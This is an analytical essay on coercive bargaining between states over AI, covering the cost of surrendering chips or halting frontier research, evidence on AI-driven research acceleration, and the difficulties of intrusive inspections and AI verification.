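These cases show how fear of a power shift could lead a state to refuse, but they can't prove that it usually does, because famous cases are a biased sample. Munich is famous because the next demand came so soon. Historians would have written little about a state that handed over a fort and then faced no further demands. The size of the power shift doesn't predict which states refused in these cases either, since Czechoslovakia faced one of the largest shifts and conceded.

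### How often do threats work?

Sechser's dataset of 210 compellent threats avoids some of this bias, because he tried to collect every episode that met a fixed definition. Each new threat began a new episode, so the repeated British and French threats against Germany over reparations after the First World War count separately. The dataset also includes bluffs, even ones that may be obvious to historians, because the target had to decide without knowing.

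Sechser then recorded whether the target complied in full, in part, or not at all. If the state making the demand takes what it wanted by force, that doesn't count as compliance. In 1990 Iraq rejected an American demand to leave Kuwait, and the dataset lists this as a failed threat even though the United States and its allies then drove the Iraqi army out.

The resulting success rate of about 41% is higher than in some other studies. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) puts the historical success rate of compellence at 35%, and Cebul and colleagues cite a study that found no complete success among 15 prominent American attempts.

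States that made threats failed more often when they outspent their targets than when they spent less. The gap was wider for nuclear weapons. Threats by nuclear-armed states against states without nuclear weapons succeeded in 6 of 33 cases (18.2%), compared with 45.8% for all other threats. However, few of these 33 threats invoked nuclear weapons, and Sechser thinks only one of the six successful ones plausibly did, the Soviet threat against France during the 1956 Suez crisis.

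Targets also seem to have complied more often when they believed the threat. Challengers got full compliance half the time when they mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres, but only 12.5% of the time when they did neither. This could be because many targets refuse when they suspect a bluff, or because challengers mobilise only when they care a lot about the outcome.

The dataset can't show directly whether targets resist power-shifting concessions more than other concessions. Sechser sorted demands by subject: territory, policy, reparations, leadership and a category for everything else. More than half involved territory, which could mean a fortress or a worthless strip of desert. The policy category would include demands to admit weapons inspectors as well as demands to cut tariffs. To test the argument, someone would have to judge how much each concession demanded in the 210 episodes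 would have weakened the target.

It also contains few episodes like a confrontation between the United States and China. Most threats were aimed at minor powers, and only 20 of the 242 challenger-target pairs involved one major power threatening another. The definition also leaves out pressure without a threat of force, such as an embargo like the one on Japan or a threat to cut off chips.

### Refusing in order to look tough

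*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) explains why strong challengers' threats can fail even when meeting the demand would not shift the balance of power. A state that gives in to a threat shows others that threats work on it, and may face more of them. It therefore has reason to refuse even a demand it would lose little by meeting. A challenger that understood this could ask for less or compensate the target for the damage to its reputation, and the target would then comply. Sechser argues that strong challengers are more likely to underestimate this damage, so they offer too little and their threats fail.

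The model in Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* shows how much reputation can matter. Suppose a challenger has a 50% chance of winning a war over a prize worth 1, and doesn't know whether the harm to its target from fighting would be 0.1 or 0.3. If the harm would be 0.3, the target expects to get 0.2 from fighting (0.5 − 0.3), so in a single dispute it would give up as much as 0.8 of the prize.

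Now suppose both states know that a second dispute, over another prize of the same size, will follow. If the target gives in to a large demand, the challenger learns that war would cost the target 0.3 and demands 0.8 again. If the target refuses, the challenger assumes it is the tougher kind of state and demands only 0.6 next time. Looking tough therefore leaves the target with 0.2 more in the second dispute, which is worth 0.18 today if it values next year's gains at 0.9 times this year's. It will now reject any first demand above 0.62. The challenger's chance of winning a war is 50% in both disputes, so conceding weakens the target only by damaging its reputation.

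A state can sometimes give in without looking weak. In this example, even the tougher kind of target would accept a demand of 0.6, so accepting it would not reveal which kind a state is. A challenger that already thinks its target is tough will tend to make demands this modest. Strong challengers tend to demand more, which could explain some of their failures even if no target worried about the future.

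The reputation and power-shift accounts are hard to tell apart because in both, the target worries about what will happen after it concedes. *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018) tested the reputation account on more than 200 coercive threats and found that states yield more readily when they don't expect further challenges. But a state that expected no further challenges would also have less reason to fear becoming weaker.

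A better test would compare demands that are equally public and humiliating but differ in how much they would weaken the target. If states resist to protect their reputation, they might fight as hard for a barren rock as for a fortress, since they would be seen to back down in both cases. If they resist to protect their power, they should fight harder for the fortress, even against a challenger that already knows exactly how tough they are, because losing it would still hurt their odds in a war.

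Secrecy would also help to separate concern for reputation from concern about losing bargaining power. A state that concedes quietly can keep its reputation with everyone except the challenger, but it loses as much strength as it would in public. Compensation should differ too, since money may be enough to make up for a damaged reputation, while a state that has lost a great deal of bargaining power may need something that restores its strength.

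Losing reputation and losing military strength also affect different kinds of later disputes. Cebul and colleagues suggest that reputation matters most when future disputes are likely to resemble the present one, because the challenger can then infer more from a concession about what the target will do next time. A loss of military strength weakens a state in disputes about anything. If giving up its chips weakened a lagging state's armed forces, the state would be weaker in a dispute over an island, even if nobody inferred much from the concession about how hard it would fight for land.

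Finland's refusal of Soviet demands in 1939 could be explained by concern for either power or reputation, though Sechser uses it to illustrate the importance of reputation. The details slightly favour power. The Finns offered to move the border a little but would not allow a Soviet base at Hankö, which suggests that they cared about what they were conceding as well as about being seen to concede. But a foreign base is also more humiliating than a small border change, so reputation could explain this difference too.

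Cebul and colleagues favour a simpler explanation than Sechser's. A target may reject a demand because it expects intolerable demands to follow whatever it does, without trying to teach the challenger anything. Saddam Hussein may have reasoned this way before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A target could do so even when the concession would not weaken it, as long as the challenger is already strong enough to make further demands. Cebul and colleagues treat a concession that shifts power as an especially severe form of this problem.

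### Testing the argument in experiments

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested Fearon's model of shifting power in an experiment with 72 students, who played a bargaining game anonymously in pairs for money. In each round, one player proposed how to divide a resource worth $1. If the other player rejected the first offer, each paid 20 cents and a lottery decided who would own the whole resource from then on. The proposer had a 30% chance of winning this lottery in the first round and a 70% chance in every later round. The responder could therefore reject the first offer and have a 70% chance of winning, or accept it and bargain in later rounds with only a 30% chance.

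Both groups of 36 students faced the same shift in power. The only difference was the chance that the game would continue after each round, which was 70% in one group and 30% in the other. This probability serves as the discount factor d in Fearon's condition for war, d × p′ − p > c × (1 − d)². In the 70% group, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.018, so responders should have rejected every first offer. In the 30% group, the left side is negative, and responders should have accepted any offer of at least 73 cents.

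The students played through the full set of opponents twice. The first time, the two groups rejected first offers about equally often (54% with the long future and 55% with the short one). The second time, when they understood the game better, the rates were 63% and 51%, which is only a weakly significant difference (one-sided p = 0.08). The difference was much clearer for generous offers of 70 cents or more, which responders refused 61% of the time with the long future and 35% with the short one.

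Concern for reputation can't easily explain this result, because a responder who rejected an offer did no more bargaining with that partner, and later partners didn't know what the responder had done. Some of those who turned down 70 cents seem to have done so because they expected worse offers once their odds had fallen.

The theory was less accurate at predicting how often people would refuse overall. In the short-future group, responders rejected about half of all first offers, partly because proposers offered less than the model predicts, an average of 63 cents the second time through. But responders also rejected many offers that the model predicts they would accept, so something besides what they could expect to gain from later bargaining influenced them, perhaps a dislike of unfair offers.

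Tingley's experiment also had no comparison group in which power stayed constant. A longer future makes winning the lottery more valuable while its cost stays the same, so people might have gambled more even without a shift in power. The rules of the game also imposed the shift, whereas a state that gave up forts or chips would lose power because it had handed over something useful.

Cebul and colleagues studied promises instead. In March 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to imagine advising the US government in a crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations if the United States agrees, but threatens "active measures" if it doesn't. Experts in the scenario take this threat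 to mean provocations against nearby American forces.

The researchers randomly varied two facts. Respondents read that either China or the United States was militarily superior in the region, and that China had either kept to an earlier deal with Vietnam over a different group of islands or gone back and pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then judged how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused, or even if it gave in.

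Chinese superiority made the threat more believable, by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and the promise of restraint less believable, by 0.18 points. The second effect supports the idea that strength undermines assurances, but it was about half as large as the first. Overall, respondents were less willing to resist a stronger China, by 0.18 points on a four-point scale. In Sechser's data, by contrast, stronger challengers failed more often.

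The researchers point out that respondents initially thought China about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater strength could make the threat much more convincing. If a target already takes a threat seriously, extra strength may weaken the promise more than it reinforces the threat. This could be true of the very powerful challengers in Sechser's data, though the experiment didn't test it.

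The survey is weaker evidence about concessions that shift power. The scenario didn't present the islands as a source of military strength or describe any change in the balance of power if the United States gave them up. The respondents were also ordinary citizens with nothing at stake. The researchers got similar results from a subset of respondents who more closely resembled policymakers, but real officials would have had far more information about China than a short scenario could provide.

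China's past behaviour had a larger effect on trust than its strength did. Respondents who read that China had kept its deal with Vietnam rated its promise 0.34 points more believable and were about 13% less willing to resist. Its record of restraint had no detectable effect on whether they believed the threat. In this scenario, at least, a challenger could make its promises more believable without making its threats less so.

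## How would surrendering chips or stopping frontier work shift power?

An AI chip strengthens a state less directly than a fort, which protects the valley behind it as soon as soldiers occupy it. Developers have to use the chip to train or run a model, the model has to do something useful for an army, an intelligence agency or an economy, and that use has to improve how the state would do in a dispute. Giving up chips or research shifts power only if all of these steps work. The effect also depends on how quickly the state could rebuild what it gave up, because a loss that lasts six months gives the leading state little time to exploit it.

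### How long would a loss of chips last?

A leader could ask for the chips already in the lagging state's data centres, for the chips it would otherwise add later, or for the factories that make them. A state whose supply is growing fast would recover fairly soon from handing over its existing chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's chip output has doubled every year for a long time and that chips never wear out. Each year's output is then about as large as everything the country made before. If it handed over every chip it owned, it would have the same number again a year later, which is half of what it would have had otherwise. After two years it would have three quarters, and after three years seven eighths. Recovery would take longer if output grew more slowly. Rebuilding the original stock would take about 1.7 years if output grew by half each year, and more than seven years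 if it grew by 10% a year.

On the estimates given earlier, about five weeks of Huawei's 2026 output could replace all the computing capacity at Horinger. The surrender would still set China back, because the replacement chips would otherwise have gone to other data centres, but the loss wouldn't be permanent.

For a state that can buy the newest chips, the loss is even shorter because its old chips soon matter less. Nvidia's B200s are so much more powerful than its older H100s that a stock of H100s soon provides only a small part of such a state's computing power. A state that can't buy B200s has more reason to keep its old chips. If China gave up its foreign chips, for example, it would have to replace them with weaker ones from factories that are already short of capacity. The argument that chips age too fast to matter is therefore weakest for states that can't buy the newest ones, and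 these are the states most likely to face the demand.

A country that forgoes new chips loses nothing on the first day, but its loss grows quickly. In the doubling example, a country that kept its stock and added nothing for a year would end the year with half the chips it would otherwise have had, the same number as if it had surrendered its whole stock at the start and then kept adding chips as planned. After two years it would have a quarter. How easily it could reverse the decision depends on where its chips come from. It could restart its own production lines, but it could resume buying from abroad only if the seller's government agreed, and that government may be the one that made the demand.

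Of the things a leading state might ask China to give up, chip factories would take the longest to rebuild. Anthropic, which campaigns for American export controls on chip technology, says that Beijing began its main chip subsidies years before the controls, and that Chinese chipmakers still lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. They also depend on foreign firms for some servicing of their older machines, and they can't make high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, on a large scale. If this is even roughly right, China couldn't easily replace chipmaking equipment that it dismantled, because the United States and its allies control the sale of the best machines.

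Having fewer chips would also slow research, though not in proportion. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In this model, a laboratory that lost half its research compute would slow down by about 27%, and it could make up the loss with about 76% more labour. But AI systems now do part of the labour, and they run on chips too. If AI systems did all the labour, losing half the chips would halve both compute and labour, and progress would be half as fast.

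### What would a halt cost?

A state that stopped frontier AI work would keep its chips, researchers and existing models, and its companies and armed forces could still find new uses for those models. It would lose the better models it would have trained and the experience of training them. Some researchers might leave for countries where they could continue, and the rest would get out of practice. Both losses are hard to predict and would depend on how long the halt lasted.

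A lagging state could end a halt much more easily than it could get back chips it had surrendered. This matters for the commitment problem because, if the leader broke its promises, a state that had only stopped work could start again with the same people and machines, and the leader would know this in advance. But the lagging state couldn't recover the lost time, so its threat to resume is strongest early, before the leader has moved far ahead.

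Suppose two developers each advance by one unit of progress a year, and one is a year behind the other. If the lagging developer stops for a year and the leader doesn't, the gap grows from one unit to two, and the lagging developer then needs two years at that pace to reach the leader's current position. If both stop, the gap stays at one unit.

Now suppose that better models speed up AI research, so that each developer's progress doubles every year it keeps working. The leader, which made one unit of progress last year, makes two this year, then four, then eight. Over the same three years, the lagging developer makes one, then two, then four. A developer that halts later resumes work at the pace it had when it stopped. The numbers are invented, and real progress is unlikely to be this regular.

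| | Time lag after the year | Gap after the year, constant progress | Gap after the year, accelerating progress | Gap two years later, constant progress | Gap two years later, accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 1 year | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| One-sided halt | 2 years | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Mutual halt | 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If a developer that is one year behind halts for a year while its rival continues, it ends up two years behind, whether progress is constant or accelerating. But as research speeds up, a year of lag contains more and more progress. With constant progress, the halt widens the gap by one unit of progress, and that added gap stays the same. With accelerating progress, the halt also adds one unit at first, but the added gap grows to four units two years later. The effect of a year's pause in an ordinary industry, such as steel, wouldn't compound like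 this unless steel helped people invent better ways of making steel.

The gap compounds only if each developer's pace depends on its own models. If the lagging developer could use the leader's models for its research, it might resume at the leader's pace after the halt, and the gap would stay at three units. A leader that kept its best research models to itself would therefore be asking for a much larger concession than one that sold them to everybody.

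A mutual halt freezes the existing lead. Whether this hurts the lagging developer depends on what would have happened otherwise. In the accelerating case, the gap after three years is eight units if nobody stops and four if both stop for the first year. The halt doesn't close the gap, but it delays the point at which the gap becomes very large. A lagging state that expected to catch up would see the same halt as a loss. The halt would also preserve any existing advantage in chips.

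### Is AI research really speeding up?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models' abilities, measures their "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed this horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. At the original pace the horizon grows eightfold in a year, so if two developers started level and one stopped for a year, its models could then handle tasks only an eighth as long as those the other's new models could.

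An eightfold difference in task length may not be an eightfold difference in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that multiplying human time by a given factor always adds the same difficulty. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, but outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. For the tasks of several hours that models now attempt, a constant doubling time therefore looks more like the constant-progress case in the table than the accelerating one.

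The trend seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and one plausible kind of error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. They may also be a poor guide to everyday research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For tasks that the models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those at the two companies.

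Better evidence of acceleration comes from a single company, Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

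METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The redactions make the 80% figure hard to check. They also suggest that Anthropic's know-how is valuable to competitors, and that a laboratory returning from a halt couldn't learn everything it had missed from published papers.

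Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger boost to researchers' labour. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the boost to labour has to be roughly the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, therefore puts the present boost at around ten times and expects it to grow as the models improve.

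Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, but a company whose researchers work faster also has reason to buy more compute for their experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI has made researchers much more productive, but finds only moderate evidence that the process would keep accelerating without more chips. A shortage of compute for experiments hasn't prevented a doubling, but it could still hold research back later.

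This disagreement affects which concession would hurt a lagging state more. If progress depends heavily on experiments, a state that gave up its chips would slow down a lot, while a halted state could make up some ground by adding chips before it resumed. If AI labour can drive progress with few experiments, a small stock of chips might be enough to sustain it, and losing time would hurt more than losing chips. A lagging state that doesn't know which is true has reason to resist both demands.

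METR's findings provide little direct evidence about the balance between countries. The Anthropic assessment compared the company with its own past and didn't measure any Chinese laboratory. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic has pulled ahead, but METR also considered that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. If Chinese laboratories are speeding up at the same rate with their own models, a one-sided halt would set China back more than it would have a year ago. If they aren't, China is already falling behind.

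Faster progress on tests also doesn't mean faster progress in general. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones. METR's update included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Negotiating, planning a campaign and running a ministry look more like those tasks than like programming.

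### Would copying wipe out the lead?

In the illustration, the lagging developer relies entirely on its own work, but real laboratories also copy others' work. They distill better models, download models whose developers have published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), hire one another's staff, and perhaps steal. If a lagging state could copy most of what it missed, a one-year halt might put it only a few months further behind.

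In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is one reason they doubt that society can rely on keeping AI out of the wrong hands. Some scholars also argue that spies would make any lead short-lived. Anthropic is more confident that the United States can keep its advantage, and thinks that tighter chip controls, combined with measures against copying, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

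A follower can copy only the models it has access to. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that AI companies have internal models more powerful than their public ones. These internal models also speed up the companies' own research. If the gap between them and public models grows, a follower could match every public model and still fall further behind. Open models may also help less in future. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories, which have published many of the best open models, seem to be withholding their strongest ones.

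A state that copies a model still needs chips to run it, so the more freely models spread, the more the balance of power between the two states depends on chips. When models spread freely, the lagging state has less reason to refuse a halt, since it could copy much of what it missed, but more reason to refuse to give up its chips.

### Does a lead in AI give a state leverage?

If the leader ends up with better models and more chips, the worst possibility for a lagging state is that this advantage eventually becomes decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues against racing for a decisive advantage but describes how one might arise. Once AI can do most of the work of improving AI, it might become far more capable than people within a short time. Some analysts worry that such a system could find an enemy's submarines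 and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. A nuclear-armed lagging state would then lose its nuclear deterrent.

If there is such a threshold, a lag of a year or two could matter more than any previous gap in weapons technology, because the leader might cross it before its rival could respond. The situation resembles Fearon's example of a river, where an enemy that gains a foothold on the far bank can overrun the rest of the territory. Even a short one-sided halt could be fatal for the lagging state if the leader was close to the threshold.

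Fearon himself argues, in work that Rendall and colleagues cite, that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find submarines or stop missiles, and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them. A state that fears for its submarines can build more, add decoys or hide its missiles in other ways. Each of these is easier than finding every weapon at once, and a disarming attack fails if it misses a few warheads. New ideas also have to go through procurement and production before a military can use them. A state that designs a better sensor, for example, still has to build thousands of them and put them in the sea.

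Kapoor and colleagues make a broader case for slow change. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still need clinical trials, which take years. They also doubt that AI is close to doing research by itself. When they gave AI agents open-ended research projects, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Those technologies transformed economies without behaving like a separate, superior species.

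If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the military, a lagging state would have time to respond. The leader's advantage would show up first in laboratories, then in some companies, and only later in economic output and military strength. A two-year lag in models might make little difference to the balance of power if both states needed ten years to reorganise their armies and industries around AI. The lagging state could even end up ahead if it put its weaker models to use faster. Anthropic considers this possible.

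But their argument is mainly about civilian life, and some military uses need no new factories. Anthropic expects governments to need only weeks to deploy a new AI capability for finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms. Its model Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A state with such a model can protect its own systems and break into those of a rival that has nothing comparable. A Chinese analyst quoted by Anthropic compared his country to someone still sharpening swords while the other side had set up a Gatling gun.

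A lead in AI probably brings an advantage in hacking sooner than in other areas, and the American and British tests of Kimi K3 suggest that the United States is well ahead there. It is less clear that a government could use this advantage to extract concessions. Threatening to attack through a particular flaw is difficult, because a target that learns which flaw can fix it. The advantage seems better suited to spying and sabotage than to open threats, though a state that could repeatedly shut down its rival's power grid could threaten to do it again without revealing how.

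The slow-diffusion view seems more plausible for economic strength and for weapons that have to be built, and the fast view seems more plausible for hacking. Neither view shows whether a decisive threshold exists, and METR's measurements can't either, because nobody knows how to convert a longer time horizon into a chance of winning a war. In the example with the yearly prize, the lagging state would rather fight once the concession raised the leader's odds above about 57%, but a year's halt could raise those odds by 20 percentage points or not at all.

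If power grows gradually with AI, the leader could make demands small enough to accept. A state can surrender a few chips or halt work for a month, and Fearon's model predicts that a threatened state will then concede a little at a time. If power instead jumps when AI passes some threshold, even a small concession could be too much when that threshold is close. The two governments may well disagree about which situation they are in. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side is likely to form its own view of how AI affects the balance of power. A leader that thinks the threshold is ten years away could regard a six-month halt as a modest request, while a lagging state that thinks the threshold is one year away could regard the same halt as giving up its independence.

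## Why are intrusive inspections hard to accept?

Intrusive inspections are hard to accept because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. This is a problem even though inspection looks like the mildest of the three demands, since it lets the state keep its chips and go on developing models. Someone who enters a data centre to count chips also sees where the power lines come in and how the guards control the doors. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that such visits could reveal what hardware is installed, its vulnerabilities and the site's security systems. Checks on what the chips are doing could expose training methods or the abilities of unreleased models. Even after the lagging state expelled the inspectors, a leader could use what they had learned to copy its work, plan sabotage, or judge how much pressure it can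 stand.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is the danger that openness poses to the state being inspected. Fear of secret cheating can't explain much on its own, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rivals look wherever they liked if doing so were safe.

In the model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to stop it. Any deal has to meet a transparency requirement and a security requirement. Under the transparency requirement, monitoring must catch cheating often enough that it is not worthwhile. Under the security requirement, monitoring must not reveal so much about the first state that the second would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal.

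Suppose a lagging state would gain 3 by secretly building a forbidden model, but would lose the benefit of the deal, worth 1, if inspectors caught it. It will comply only if the chance of being caught is at least 75%. If the gain were 9, the chance would have to be at least 90%.

For the security requirement, return to the yearly prize worth 10 in total, where peace is worth 5 to the leader and fighting 4. Now suppose that what the inspectors learn raises its chance of winning from 50% to 65%. Fighting is then worth 5.5, and the leader will keep the deal only if it gets at least that much. If the lagging state can expect 5 by keeping the inspectors out, the two states need 10.5 between them, and there is only 10 to share. The deal survives only if the access needed to catch 75% of cheating raises the leader's odds to no more than 60%. (These numbers simplify the model, in which a secret programme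 can also fail.)

A believable threat makes inspection easier to accept. If the lagging state valued keeping the inspectors out at only 4, because the leader might punish it for refusing, a deal could survive until the leader's odds reached 70%.

Coe and Vaynman also show that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Whether a deal is possible therefore depends on how much else a state exposes as it becomes more open. Inspectors have to search harder for things that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and they see more on each visit if the state keeps other secrets in the same place.

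Arms control history gives this argument some support. Between the world wars, spies and newspapers could track battleships, so the Washington naval treaty needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed them, and Britain objected to inspection, partly because it would have revealed how low its military stocks were, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". A state that is short of AI chips has a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

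The United States and the Soviet Union worked around this problem in the 1980s, when they negotiated a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. They later proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. This arrangement would miss some violations, but both governments decided it would catch enough.

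The Soviet leadership had also come to believe that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Officials who say that inspectors would endanger the country may be protecting themselves, and an outsider can't easily tell whether they are.

### The inspections of Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and dismantle Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors anyway, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

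Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspections because Saddam Hussein feared for his life. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him while the inspections were under way, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. UNSCOM's inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. They needed access to the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. In recordings captured after the invasion, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

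Their fears had some basis, although the extent of the spying and who approved it are still disputed. In January 1999, after press reports about spying, the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept coded radio messages between Iraqi security services. Officials said that UNSCOM had requested the equipment and that UN resolutions called for such help, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The United States reportedly gave UNSCOM's leaders the messages that concerned banned weapons and kept the rest. Newspapers also reported that the information helped Washington choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes.

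UNSCOM had also eavesdropped itself. According to TIME, an inspector persuaded Israeli intelligence to supply scanners, which the inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks. Richard Butler, who ran UNSCOM from 1997, told Middle East Quarterly that UNSCOM's ties to intelligence agencies were legal, and that it had formed them because Iraq was deceiving it on a massive scale.

The most damaging allegation came in a March 1999 Washington Post report, which Springer describes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. American technicians had installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and had allegedly hidden antennas in it, without telling UNSCOM, to pick up conversations between Iraqi commanders and their units. The White House and the State Department declined to comment. Butler and his predecessor said they had known nothing about it.

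The administration argued that Iraq was to blame, because it had the same institutions guarding its weapons and its regime. That may be fair, but the trade-off was still hard to escape, because nobody could eavesdrop on the people hiding the weapons without also eavesdropping on those protecting the president.

Iraq's behaviour has other explanations. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the invasion, reported that Iraq had resisted long-term monitoring because it associated inspectors with continued sanctions. Many analysts thought Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, though Coe and Vaynman reject this. Iraq also had real programmes to hide in the early 1990s, and inspectors learned of some of them only because Saddam's son-in-law defected. Coe and Vaynman believe there would have been no war without the trade-off. This is less certain, because Washington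 might have wanted Saddam gone even if it had known he was disarmed.

American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it had weapons. A lagging state that refuses AI inspections for security reasons could likewise convince the leading state that it is hiding a forbidden project.

### What would AI inspectors see?

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on it to argue that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because AI will probably spread through civilian and military life, and inspecting a widely used technology tends to reveal other secrets too. It also argues that an agreement covering only superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could succeed even if the trade-off between verification and secrecy was less than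 ideal. Coe and Vaynman's model supports this up to a point. The more both states would lose from a race, the more a state has to lose by cheating, and the less intrusive inspections need to be.

Researchers have proposed many ways to verify that each state is keeping to an AI agreement. The following table groups them by what they check.

| Type of check | What it establishes | What else it could reveal | How ready it is |
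|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | How many AI chips a state has and where they are | How short of chips it is, and which sites to attack | Inspectors could count chips now; remote tracking needs engineering work |
| Monitoring chip plants | How many chips the plants make and where the chips go | Manufacturing methods, failure rates, dependence on foreign machines | Satellites can watch construction now; inspections inside plants need some research |
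| On-site inspection | Whether a data centre matches its owner's description | Its layout, power supply and security | Ready now, but needs many inspectors |
| Checks on chip use | Whether chips are doing forbidden work | Code, training data, models' abilities, military projects | Rough checks exist; reliable ones are years away |
| Checks on researchers | Whether people are doing forbidden research | Who knows what, and who might be willing to defect | Interviews and whistleblower schemes could start now |

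Chip tracking exposes the least about what a state is doing with AI. One of the 20 verification and enforcement methods that Ansari (2026) rates for readiness in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* would locate a chip by timing its replies to servers in known places, since no signal can travel faster than light. Setting it up and running it for several years might cost less than $1 million. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this method might reveal only a chip's general location, but that chips would probably need better protection against tampering before it could be used.

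Even a simple chip registry would tell the leader something new about China. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. With a registry, the leader would learn who owns those chips and which companies and sites matter most.

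Chip plants are easy to find because they are large and few. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. For China, however, the plants are a weak point. An inspector who learned how many usable chips a Chinese plant produced, and which machines were limiting its output, would have information that Washington could use to tighten its export controls.

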